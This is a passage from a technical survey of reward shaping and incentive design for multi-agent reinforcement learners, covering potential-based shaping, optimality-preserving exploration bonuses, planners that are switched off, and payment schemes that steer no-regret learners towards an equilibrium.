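Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria when there are several learners. ("Stochastic game" is another name for a Markov game.) Each agent $i$ can have a different potential $\Phi_i$.

The reason is the same cancellation. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of every policy for agent $i$ by the same amount, $-\Phi_i(s)$, where $s$ is the state the agent starts from. The agent therefore gains exactly as much from switching policies as it did before shaping, so every equilibrium of the shaped game is an equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko published a proof of this direction in 2011, while the paper by Lu and colleagues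 was under review. They later extended the result to potentials that change over time, which is useful for an authority that is itself learning.

Lu and colleagues prove a limited converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, there *may exist* a game in which it changes the equilibrium, but they do not show that it does so in every game. Their proof constructs one such game. In the first state, a single player chooses between a direct route to the last state and a detour, and the other players' actions make no difference. The shaping reward favours the detour by $\Delta$ more than any potential could explain, and the proof sets the environment's reward for the direct route at $\Delta/2$. If $\Delta$ is positive, the player prefers the direct route without shaping and the detour with it.

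So a designer who knows nothing about the game can rely only on potential-based shaping to preserve the equilibria. Other kinds of shaping can still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged. For example, a fine of 0.5 for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is not potential-based, but mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

### What invariance rules out

The theorem limits what an authority can achieve with shaping that leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Such shaping may influence which equilibrium the agents learn, but it can't make cooperation an equilibrium if it wasn't one already.

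The stag hunt is the favourable case for reward shaping. In a two-step version, each agent first walks to the forest, where the stag is, or to the field, where the hares are, and then hunts. Suppose there is no discounting and each agent has a potential of 2 for being in the forest. An agent that enters the forest then receives 2 and loses 2 when the hunt is over, whatever its partner did. Hunting stag alone still earns a total of 0 and hunting hare earns 3, so both agents hunting hare and both hunting stag remain equilibria. But an agent that rarely entered the forest now has a reason to try it, and may meet its partner there.

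In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, shaping does not change the incentive to defect. The game ends after one decision, so the shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ in all four cells of the payoff table, and adding the same number to every payoff leaves the differences between them unchanged.

An authority might try to get around this by giving a potential of 3 to a final state called "both cooperated", but that breaks the condition that final potentials are zero. The potential would act as a bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation, raising its payoff to 6, against 5 for defecting. This would change the game, which is what the condition prevents. The fine of more than 2 that makes cooperation dominant also changes the game, as does the insurance in the stag hunt, which removes the equilibrium in which both agents hunt hare.

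The limit is less severe when the game is repeated. If two agents play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely and remember what happened, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. With the payoffs used here, this is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least one half. Cooperation is then already an equilibrium, and shaping may help learners find it. According to Lu and colleagues, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman used "social" shaping rewards for this purpose in the repeated game in 2008, but did not prove that these rewards preserve the equilibria.

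Designers also need to choose a good potential. Ng and his co-authors suggested using the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from it under the best policy. Lu and colleagues extend this to games by using the agent's expected return at equilibrium. An agent could then judge an action by its immediate reward alone, because the potential already accounts for later rewards. Nobody knows these values before learning starts, so designers have to approximate them. If a game has several equilibria, each has its own values. The authority then has to pick one to aim for, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose.

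### Bonuses that change the best policy

Many useful intrinsic rewards are not potential-based. A common kind gives an agent a bonus for visiting states it has rarely seen or for encountering observations it did not predict. These bonuses help an agent explore when the environment's rewards are rare, but the agent can also end up mainly pursuing the bonuses. In one experiment that Forbes and colleagues describe, an agent with a bonus for unpredictable observations became "addicted" to a screen that flashed random images.

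Their own example is a small grid world called DoorKey, in which a single agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, where it receives a reward of 1. The agent also gets a bonus of $\alpha/n$ on its $n$th visit to a square within an episode. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and a discount factor of 0.995, reaching the goal one step later reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005. Staying for one step on a square it has visited once before counts as a second visit and gives the agent a bonus of 0.01, and staying for another step gives it about 0.007. These bonuses are larger than the loss from waiting, so the best policy is now to delay reaching the goal.

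A designer can lower $\alpha$ until the dawdling stops, but the bonus then helps less with exploration. Several methods keep the bonus while preserving the original optimum.

*Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping* (PIES), by Behboudian and colleagues, multiplies the bonus by a coefficient that falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training, so by the end the agent is learning from the environment's reward alone.

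*Potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), the method in the 2024 paper by Forbes and colleagues, gives the agent its bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. The deduction has to account for discounting. In a three-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps, the agent loses about 2.35 on the last step. Discounted to the start of the episode, that loss is 1.9, the same as the two bonuses combined. A generalisation, *generalised reward matching* (GRM), lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, for example ten steps after giving it.

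The proof for PBIM requires that a bonus never depend on what the agent does later. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but bonuses for "empowerment", which reward an agent for keeping many future options open, generally don't. Since bonuses and deductions cancel over every possible episode, the argument should also hold for several agents. Forbes and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the settings their method covers, but their experiments have only one agent.

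They tested the methods in DoorKey with the settings above and a limit of 640 steps per episode. Training lasted 10 million steps.

| Reward scheme | Million steps until training settled | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never settled | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 2.88 | 60.5 |
| PBIM | 1.67 | 51.8 |
| GRM, bonus taken back after 10 steps | 1.50 | 37.1 |
| GRM, bonus taken back after 1 step | 2.62 | 36.3 |

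All versions of PBIM and GRM in the table are normalised, meaning they subtract the average bonus from each bonus. Episode length is a good measure here because it reflects the environment's objective and excludes the bonus. Without a bonus, the agent hardly ever reached the goal. With the plain bonus, it reached the goal but took about 24 more steps than with the best version of GRM. In an easier setting with a smaller bonus and a lower discount factor, all the schemes took between 35 and 38 steps, so the plain bonus did little harm there.

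PBIM's 51.8 steps are more surprising, because the method provably preserves the environment's optimal policies. The trained agent still fell well short of them, since that proof doesn't guarantee that a learner will find an optimal policy. Neither PBIM without the normalisation nor the one-step version of GRM ever learned to reach the goal.

Delayed deductions can also become very large in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 after 999 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, ran into this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are very hard to score. PBIM never scored. GRM did significantly worse than the plain exploration bonus. PIES started well, but its score fell sharply as the bonus faded towards zero at the halfway point of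 training, and it never recovered.

Their alternative, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), adjusts a bonus only where it would change the agent's preferences. The agent separately estimates the environment reward and the bonus reward that will follow each action. If an action's estimated environment reward is lower than the current policy's, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action's estimated total is lower too. If it is at least as high, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the total at least as high. The bonuses can therefore continue indefinitely and differ between actions, which the potential-based methods don't allow.

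A variant that phases this correction in gradually scored significantly higher than the plain bonus over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). The proof assumes that the agent's value estimates are correct and that training doesn't settle on a policy that could clearly be improved by changing one action in one state. The experiments use neural networks to estimate the values. Early estimates are poor, which is why the variant phases the correction in and why the guarantee is weakest at the start of training.

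These methods would restore defection if they were applied to an authority's fine in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. PIES would phase the fine out, and PBIM would refund it at the end of the game. Because cooperating earns less from the environment than defecting, ADOPS would adjust the incentives until cooperating was worse overall too. Each method would be working correctly, since it is meant to protect the agent's original objective, but in a social dilemma that objective is what leads agents to defect.

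### LIGS and the shared reward

Some central shapers are designed not to change the agents' objective. *LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate learner, the Generator, that observes a team of agents and creates intrinsic rewards for them. The Generator chooses in each state whether to switch its rewards on and receives a fixed penalty each time it does, so it learns to intervene only where this is useful. It is trained to maximise the team's reward, with a bonus when the agents try combinations of states and actions that are new to them.

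While the rewards are on, the agents receive

$$F_t = \theta_t - \gamma^{-1}\theta_{t-1}$$

where $\theta_t$ is a number the Generator picks at step $t$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ gives $\gamma^t\theta_t - \gamma^{t-1}\theta_{t-1}$, so the terms cancel in the same way as potentials do. The method also sets $\theta$ to zero whenever the rewards switch on or off. Every stretch of intrinsic reward therefore adds up to zero, and Mguni and colleagues prove that the team's optimal return is the same with the Generator as without it.

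LIGS provably preserves the original objective, but it applies only to teams in which all agents share one reward. The Generator therefore has no conflict of interest to resolve, and its objective matches the agents' apart from its switching costs and novelty bonus. The agents' problem is coordination. In one test, two agents could collect an apple only if both tried at the same moment, and an agent that tried alone lost points. The Generator learned to switch its rewards on near an apple only when both agents were within two squares of it. LIGS also beat the methods it was compared with on all the *StarCraft II* maps tested, with three runs per method.

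The implementation may not match the proof exactly. The appendix gives a discount factor of 0.95 in the formula for the intrinsic reward, but 0.99 in the training settings. If the agents discounted at 0.99, the terms would no longer cancel, and each unit of $\theta$ would leave a remainder of roughly −0.04. This is small for a single step but could add up over many steps. The good results don't depend on the proof, since the experiments measure performance in the environment directly.

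### Norms as rewards

Institutions for software agents have traditionally restricted what agents may do. *GOV-REK* (Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann, 2024) describes earlier designs of this kind, including one that removes options altogether: the governing layer is queried at every step for the list of permitted actions. A norm can also work through the reward, so that the agent keeps the option but is penalized for using it, as under the fishing limits of Cheang and colleagues.

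A fine of that kind deliberately changes the original objective by penalizing an action that the environment rewards. No potential could reproduce the fine, because it depends on the action itself and the agent never gets it back.

A designer could express a conservation norm as a potential $\Phi$ that rises with the amount of resource left. An agent that depletes the resource would then receive an immediate penalty, which could help it learn about consequences that would otherwise take many steps to appear. But the shaping rewards would add up to the same total whatever the agent did, so if overfishing was the better strategy before, it still would be, and an agent that had finished learning would have no reason to follow the norm. A norm meant to make agents act against their interests has to change the equilibria.

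### Governance kernels

GOV-REK aims for something in between. A *governance kernel* is a simple pattern of extra rewards over the states of the environment or the agents' joint actions. One kernel might form a smooth hill of reward around a location, so that neighbouring places have similar rewards. The system can add kernels together to form more complicated patterns. In the main example, agents have to cooperate to deliver a package and get very little reward from the environment until they succeed.

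The authority finds good kernels by trial and error. It trains agents briefly under many different kernels, discards the worst, and trains them under the rest for three times as long. It repeats this for several rounds, randomly changing some of the best kernels between rounds.

Rana and colleagues say that their method always satisfies the constraints of potential-based shaping because they normalise the extra rewards, dividing each one by the product of the kernel's total reward and the number of agents. This limits the size of the rewards but doesn't make them cancel out.

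A kernel can create an equilibrium that potential-based shaping cannot. If all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are divided by ten, mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.3 and defecting against a cooperator gives 0.5. A kernel that rewards only mutual cooperation adds 0.5 after normalisation with two agents. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 0.8, so neither gains by defecting. Small rewards can also add up in longer games. A bonus of 0.01 per step that an agent can collect forever is worth 1 in total at a discount factor of 0.99.

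The claim also conflicts with another use that Rana and colleagues propose, which is applying a kernel to the payoff table of a social dilemma to encourage cooperation. The kernel can make one-shot cooperation stable only by changing the game's equilibria. An authority might want stable cooperation or preserved equilibria, but it can't promise both.

Guarantees of this kind have failed before. Forbes and colleagues report that a 2015 method for turning arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones looked sound until Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that it could lead agents to poor actions after the first step of an episode.

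### Is an intact objective a reason for trust?

Potential-based shaping gives an agent that relies on an authority less reason to worry about the authority's purpose. The shaping rewards add up to the same total for every policy, so the authority can't use them to make a bad policy the agent's best one. The agent can rely on this without knowing the authority's motives, and if the authority publishes its potentials, anyone who can observe the states can check each shaping reward.

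This protection, however, holds only if the authority keeps giving the shaping reward through the last step. If the three rooms of the corridor instead have potentials of 0, −5 and −8, the agent loses 4.5 and then 2.2 before it gets 8 back on the last step. If the authority withdraws the shaping reward just before that step, the agent is 6.48 worse off in discounted terms.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the equilibria without being neutral between them, because an authority could use the potentials to influence which one the agents reach. In a stag hunt, it could guide them towards hare. Where two equilibria favour different agents, it could steer learning towards the one that benefits the agent it prefers, and still truthfully say that it had left everyone's objective intact.

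The case for changing the game is stronger than the term "distorting incentives" suggests. With a fine of 2.5 for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperate, each gets 3 instead of 1, and neither is fined. The fine changes what each agent maximises while it learns, but each is much better off by its original standard, the environment return, so an agent that understood both games would have good reason to want the fine.

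As we saw earlier, a fine of 0.9 leaves both agents with 0.1. The fine changes their rewards but not the equilibrium, so the agents couldn't have decided which fine to welcome by checking whether the equilibrium had changed. They would do better to compare what each of them receives from the environment, minus what it pays the authority, with what it would have received without the authority. They can't use the shaped return for this, because the authority can raise it by paying for any behavior, as with the bonus for defecting. The sum of the agents' rewards isn't enough either, since one agent may lose while the total rises.

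This comparison assumes that the environment's reward is the agent's real interest. A designer chose that reward too, and might have built in some concern for other agents from the start. But to judge the authority, an agent needs some fixed standard that the authority can't rewrite.

When an authority claims only to help agents learn, as in LIGS, agents have good reason to trust it if it leaves their objectives intact, but this is a poor requirement for authorities in general. An authority that promises to preserve every equilibrium cannot keep that promise and also solve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because the only equilibrium there is mutual defection. Agents in that dilemma may rightly prefer an authority that changes the game, especially if they can refuse its terms.

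## How do incentives change the course of learning, and what happens when they stop?

A reinforcement learner does best in a *stationary* environment, where the same action in the same state always yields the same average reward. A Markov game isn't stationary for any one agent, because the other agents change their policies as they learn. An authority that adjusts its incentives adds to the problem, since an agent's estimates may then be based on incentives that no longer apply.

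The authority can also misjudge an incentive if it reviews the results before the agents have adapted. The Q-learner described earlier began to cooperate only after eleven fined defections. An authority that reviewed its fine of 3 after five rounds would have seen only defection, and might have raised the fine even though it was already high enough. MetaGrad's tax experiment went wrong in a related way, because its welfare score rose before the skilled agents had learned to work less.

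### How fast the authority should move

One remedy is for the authority to change its incentives much more slowly than the agents learn. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) describes the agents' learning as

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k\big(f(x_k,p_k) - x_k\big)$$

where $x_k$ stands for the agents' strategies at step $k$, $p_k$ for the incentives, $f$ for the strategies that the agents' learning rule moves them towards, and $a_k$ for the size of their step. The authority updates $p_k$ with a step size $b_k$ of its own. Both step sizes shrink over time, but $b_k$ shrinks faster, so that $b_k/a_k$ approaches zero. If $a_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $b_k = k^{-1}$, for example, the authority's step size is about a sixth of the agents' at step 100 and a fortieth at step 10,000.

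According to *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), players may treat the incentives as approximately static if the incentives change more slowly than the players learn. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) treats the agents' learning as a fast process and the incentives as a slow one, and analyses them separately. This makes the mathematics easier, because one can first work out where the agents settle under fixed incentives, and then how the incentives change if the agents have always nearly settled.

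*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* proves that, under its assumptions, the agents' strategies get ever closer to the equilibrium for the current incentives, and that strategies and incentives together converge to the social optimum. Unlike MetaGrad, its method doesn't require the authority to know the agents' learning rule. The agents' strategies must still converge when the incentives are fixed, and *Inducing Social Optimality* acknowledges that its own method can't converge if they don't.

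An authority that changes incentives slowly is easier for agents to learn from, but it leaves bad incentives in place for longer. Because its updates keep shrinking, it eventually becomes too slow to respond if the environment's own rewards change.

### Switching the authority off

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) directly tested what happens when incentives stop. They added a planner to the two simple learners described earlier, which start with a one-in-four chance of cooperating. The planner looks one learning step ahead and can add or subtract up to 3 from each learner's reward. It had the same step size as the learners, so the results about slow authorities don't apply here.

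In all three games, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt, and the cooperator gets 0 in both. In the third game, *Chicken*, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 2. Chicken involves greed but no fear, because the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

From the welfare it expects, the planner subtracts a cost of

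$$\alpha \lVert V^p \rVert_2, \qquad \alpha = 0.0002$$

where $V^p$ lists the incentives that each learner can expect. Bonuses and fines of the same size cost the same. The coefficient looks negligible, but the planner weighs the cost against the gain from a single learning step, which is also very small.

The cost term affects which incentives the planner uses. A bonus for cooperating and an equal fine for defecting change the difference in payoff between the two actions by the same amount. When an agent cooperates a quarter of the time, a bonus of 1 costs 0.25 per round on average and a fine of 1 costs 0.75. When it cooperates 99 per cent of the time, the bonus costs 0.99 and the fine 0.01. So in the prisoner's dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation and later switched to fining defection. Its incentives approached zero as defections became rare.

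After 4,000 rounds, Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the learners play another 4,000. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | Never a planner | With the planner | 4,000 rounds after switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

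Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because it is an equilibrium there even without incentives. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice whenever the partner does so more than half the time. The learners started below that point and would have drifted to hunting hare without the planner. Once the planner had raised both learners' probability of hunting stag above one half, their own rewards were enough to keep them hunting stag.

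Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the learners went back to defecting. It isn't one in Chicken either, but once one agent returns to defecting, the other does better by continuing to cooperate, so total welfare falls only slightly, from 6 to 5.5. The 53.8 per cent for Chicken has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Cooperation may also still have been falling when the experiment ended, because an agent that hardly ever defects rarely finds out that defecting brings a higher reward and can take a long time to stop cooperating.

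The prisoner's dilemma result also shows that the size of an authority's incentives can be a poor measure of its importance. By the end of training, the planner was giving agents almost no incentives, yet cooperation still depended on it completely.

These results use exact values for the expected rewards. When the planner had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2 per cent in Chicken, and the planner gave out several times as much in incentives as it did with exact values. Mutual cooperation still reached 96.0 per cent in the stag hunt, probably because imperfect incentives are enough when the target outcome is already an equilibrium.

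In another variant, the planner could only move rewards from one agent to the other. This made little difference in Chicken, but cooperation in the stag hunt fell to 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 45 points. This spread suggests that agents cooperated almost completely in some runs and failed to cooperate in others. To encourage cooperation in a stag hunt, the planner needs to make mutual defection worse for both agents or mutual cooperation better for both, and it can't do either by redistributing rewards.

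### Steering with payments that fade

Baumann's learners follow one particular learning rule. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2024 paper) assumes much less about the agents. An agent's *regret* after $T$ rounds is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned it in those rounds and what it actually earned, payments included. A *no-regret learner* has an average regret per round that approaches zero. For standard algorithms, total regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

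The authority, which Zhang and colleagues call a mediator, knows the game and a bound on the agents' regret, but not how the agents learn. In each round it offers payments that depend on what the agents do, but it can't impose fines. It aims to make play approach a target equilibrium and the average payment approach zero, both as $T$ grows.

Suppose that all payoffs in the game lie between 0 and 1, each agent has a finite list of actions, and all agents act at once. The payment rule is then

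$$p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ departs from the target} \\ \alpha & \text{if every agent follows the target} \\ 1+\alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ follows it and another agent does not} \end{cases}$$

This is the insurance from the stag hunt with a small bonus $\alpha$ added. If the others follow the target, agent $i$ cannot gain by departing, because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus makes following it strictly better. If someone else departs, agent $i$ gets at least $1+\alpha$ for following the target and at most 1 for anything else. Following the target is therefore always better by at least $\alpha$.

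Each departure then adds at least $\alpha$ to an agent's regret, so an agent whose regret is at most $R$ can depart at most $R/\alpha$ times. With two agents, the authority pays each at most $\alpha T$ in bonuses and $R/\alpha$ in insurance.

Suppose an agent's regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most 100, so a bonus of 0.1 limits it to 1,000 departures from the target. It receives at most 2,000 in total, or 0.2 per round. With 100 million rounds and a bonus of 0.01, it departs at most one million times and receives at most two million, which is a thousand times the earlier maximum total but only 0.02 per round, a tenth of the earlier average. In general, this method makes both the average payment and the distance from the target fall at the rate $T^{-1/4}$.

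A fixed total budget isn't enough to steer agents to a target equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove this using a game with a good equilibrium, the target, and a worse one. The agents play the worse equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the payments on offer. To prevent this, the authority has to offer an agent more than ½ to deviate. The agents then choose an outcome in which the authority must actually pay more than ½.

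With a budget of 50, the authority can afford this fewer than 100 times. Those rounds add at most 100 to an agent's regret under the paper's scaling, which is within the proof's limit of $2\sqrt{T}$ once 2,500 rounds have passed. After the money runs out, the agents can play the worse equilibrium forever without further regret. A larger fixed budget only delays this, whereas the growing budget in the previous example lets the authority keep rewarding the target for as long as the agents play.

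The impossibility result concerns what an authority can guarantee for *every* no-regret learner, including learners that return to a bad equilibrium as soon as their regret allows it. It is therefore compatible with the stag hunt experiment, in which the agents kept cooperating after the incentives had stopped. Baumann's learners follow the gradient of their own reward, which does not lead them back once they are cooperating. A fixed budget may be enough for an authority that knows how its agents learn, but the authority then depends on that knowledge being correct.

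The target behavior also has to be an equilibrium without the incentives. Mutual cooperation is not one in our prisoner's dilemma, so an authority that can only give rewards would have to give each agent at least 2 for cooperating in every round, forever. Baumann's planner avoided these rewards by fining defectors.

### What the authority has to see

Steering is harder in games with several moves, where an agent's strategy includes what it would do in situations that never arise. If the authority sees complete strategies, it can still achieve the $T^{-1/4}$ rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that steering is impossible in some games if the authority sees only the moves that agents actually make and each payment has a fixed cap.

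One example is a stag hunt with $n$ players in which chance usually picks one player to choose alone. That player gets ½ for hare and nothing for stag. Occasionally, all the players hunt in turn, and each gets 1 if everyone chooses stag. Players can't tell which situation they are in. If everyone currently chooses hare, the authority could pay lone players for choosing stag, but it would have to keep paying them after everyone had switched.

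The central authority could instead pay a player that starts a group hunt by choosing stag when the next player does not choose stag. Nobody would collect this payment once everyone chose stag. But with $n$ players, each player starts a group hunt only $1/n$ as often as it chooses alone, so the payment has to be at least $n/2$. With 20 players, this minimum is ten times the highest payoff in the game.

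Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting the cap grow with the number of rounds, at the rate $T^{1/8}$. The average payment still approaches zero, but only at the rate $T^{-1/8}$. The authority therefore needs less information about the agents, but it has to offer larger payments and wait longer for the average to fall.

In games where the best equilibrium requires agents to randomise, payments whose average shrinks over time may not be enough to steer them there. The authority then also has to recommend actions, which lets it steer agents to a much wider range of equilibria.

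### Learning what the agents want

The payment rule above requires the authority to know which outcomes are equilibria, and therefore to know the agents' preferences. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the authority can learn these preferences through payments. However, raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it fails with a no-regret learner. Earlier payments still influence the learner's choices, so when it switches may depend little on the current payment.

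In their method, the authority first offers the same payment for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the actions the agent is choosing and raises it for the others, keeping the total on offer constant. Suppose an agent values two actions at 0.7 and 0.3, and the authority starts by offering 1 for each. The agent prefers the first action, so the authority moves money to the second. At payments of 0.8 and 1.2, both actions are worth 1.5 to the agent. The payments then differ by 0.4, which is how much more the agent values the first action.

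The payments may overshoot and swing back, so the authority uses their average over all rounds. It learns only the differences between an agent's payoffs, but these differences determine the agent's choices.

When there are several agents, the authority studies them one at a time. It pays the others well to follow its instructions, so that the agent being studied faces a known set of actions. It also sends that agent a special signal. The agents must have low regret for each signal separately, so that what happened under earlier signals doesn't interfere with the current measurement.

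Once the authority has estimated the game, it can steer the agents, and the gap between its average result and the best it could achieve shrinks at the rate $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds. This is slow with many agents, because the number of rounds needed grows with the number of action combinations, which is 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each. The payments needed to learn the game grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so learning is also expensive.

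This method could help an authority that can't rely on agents to report their preferences truthfully. But the authority approaches the best result for its own objective after payments, and that objective may not be the agents' welfare.

### A bonus for taking turns

An intrinsic reward can also influence which equilibrium agents reach, and no authority has to provide it. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study programs that schedule household appliances in a market where the price of electricity rises with demand.

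In one example, two consumers each want to run an appliance at the same time. If both do, each pays \$500, or \$1,000 in total. If one moves to a cheaper period, the total falls to \$800, but the one who moves pays \$550, including the cost of inconvenience, while the other pays \$250, so neither wants to move. If they took turns moving, each would pay \$400 on average.

Perera and colleagues simplify this into a repeated game. If both agents run at the preferred time, each has a cost of 1. If only one agent moves to another time, its cost is $1+p$ and the other's is 0. Taking turns is an equilibrium when $p$ is below the discount factor $\delta$, but so is never moving.

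With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.51$, most of the 1,000 simulations ended with neither agent moving. This is unsurprising, because the agent that moves first in a turn-taking arrangement lowers its discounted average cost by less than 1 per cent, from 1 if nobody ever moves to $1.5/1.51$, or about 0.993.

The intrinsic reward strengthens this incentive. An agent receives a bonus only if its cost is below its recent average, the population's cost is below average too, and it has given up some of its own advantage to lower prices for others. The bonus is proportional to what the agent gave up, with a large constant multiplier. An agent can calculate it from total demand and prices without knowing anyone else's preferences.

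With this constant set to 100, the agents in the simulations at $\delta = 0.51$ converged to taking turns, and the average cost fell from 1 to 0.75.

Perera and colleagues report that the bonus leaves the pure equilibria unchanged. This is true in the case they simulated, but it can't be true when $\delta$ is below $p$. Taking turns is then not an equilibrium of the original game, but by their payoff formula it becomes one when the bonus is added. When $\delta$ is not below $p$, the bonus helps agents find an equilibrium that already exists. By the logic of the switching-off test, taking turns could survive the removal of the bonus only where it was already an equilibrium, and it might not be very stable even there, because the margin is less than 1 per cent.

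The bonus was also very strong. In the reinforcement learning experiments, an agent that qualified for it learned from a signal in which its actual cost had a weight of only 1 per cent. The study did consider households that don't adopt the scheme. In simulations of the simplified game, both adopters and non-adopters had lower costs than when nobody adopted, although non-adopters gained more when $\delta$ was low.

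### When the environment's rewards drift

So far the rewards from the environment have stayed the same. In practice they can change, for example when prices rise or fall or sensors wear out, and an incentive that was the right size may become too large or too small. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that reward and penalise one another.

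In MATE, an existing method, agents exchange tokens with a fixed value $x$. In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains $2x$ if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector loses $x$ and the cooperator gains $x$. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection, whatever the other agent does, if $x$ is at least as large as the fear in the game and at least a third of the greed. In the game that Altmann and colleagues use, fear and greed are both 1, so a token of 1 is enough. If all the rewards become ten times larger, the token has to be worth 10, and a token of 1 no longer prevents defection. If they become ten times smaller, a token of 1 is ten times larger than necessary and far outweighs the rewards from the environment.

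DRIVE bases the incentive on the current rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours the reward it received. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

If one agent in our prisoner's dilemma repeatedly exploits the other, the defector reports 5, and the cooperator, whose average has fallen to 0, replies with −5. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the difference by ten, so the incentive stays the right size.

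The swap is complete only when exploitation persists. If the cooperator's average is still 3 when the other agent first defects, the cooperator replies with −2, and the defector gets 3, the same as it would have got by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues used averages so that agents would respond to systematic exploitation rather than to a single noisy result.

The experiments on DRIVE used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and an apple-harvesting game, with 20 runs per method. In one test the rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2 per cent of it. DRIVE kept cooperation roughly as high as before in both. MATE became much less cooperative in almost every case, and sometimes did worse than learners with no incentives at all. When the rewards stayed the same size, MATE was about as good as DRIVE in the larger games and slightly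 better at harvesting apples, so DRIVE's main advantage is its robustness to changes in reward scale.

The guarantee covers only changes that affect all agents' rewards equally, so it would not cover, for example, a fault in one agent's sensor. DRIVE also relies on agents to report honestly, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could impose unjustified penalties on others by sending false replies.

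These incentives pass between peers, so the experiments don't show how a central authority would perform. But an authority would face the same problem of scale. If all the payoffs in our prisoner's dilemma triple, the gain from exploiting a cooperator rises from 2 to 6, and a fine of 2.5 no longer deters anyone. An authority could instead promise to fine defectors 1.25 times the current gain, so the fine would rise from 2.5 to 7.5. Agents could then rely on a fixed formula even though the fine changed. However, the authority would have to measure the gain, and if it used the agents' reports, they would have a reason to understate it.

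## Can the authority and the agents exploit each other's learning?

An authority that knows how its agents learn can use payments to lead them to a good equilibrium, but it can also use that knowledge to get more work from them than it pays for. Agents can similarly fake their behaviour to influence an authority that sets incentives by watching what they do.

### Learning from a running total

Many simple learners choose whatever has paid best so far. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study what an authority can gain from an agent of this kind. Let $\sigma_i^t$ be the total that action $i$ would have earned the agent in all rounds before round $t$, and let $T$ be the number of rounds in the game. The agent is *mean-based* if

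$$\sigma_i^t < \sigma_j^t - \gamma T \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{agent picks } i \text{ in round } t) \le \gamma$$

for some $\gamma$ that approaches zero as $T$ grows. In other words, the agent hardly ever picks an action whose total has fallen well behind another's. One example is multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm in which an action's weight grows exponentially with its total.

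These totals weight old and recent rounds equally. An action with a good record therefore stays attractive long after it stops earning rewards, and an authority can exploit this by changing its terms.

### A free-fall contract

Suppose a project is worth 4 to the authority if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The authority sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard the agent worked, so it can pay only for success. The agent has three levels of effort.

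| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the agent | Agent's average gain if success pays 2 | Agent's average gain if success pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| High | 3/4 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

We assume that when two effort levels are equally good for the agent, it picks the one the authority prefers. A payment of 1 is then just enough to induce medium effort, and a payment of 2 is just enough to induce high effort. The authority earns $\tfrac12(4-1) = 1.5$ per round with the smaller payment and $\tfrac34(4-2) = 1.5$ with the larger one. No other fixed payment earns it more.

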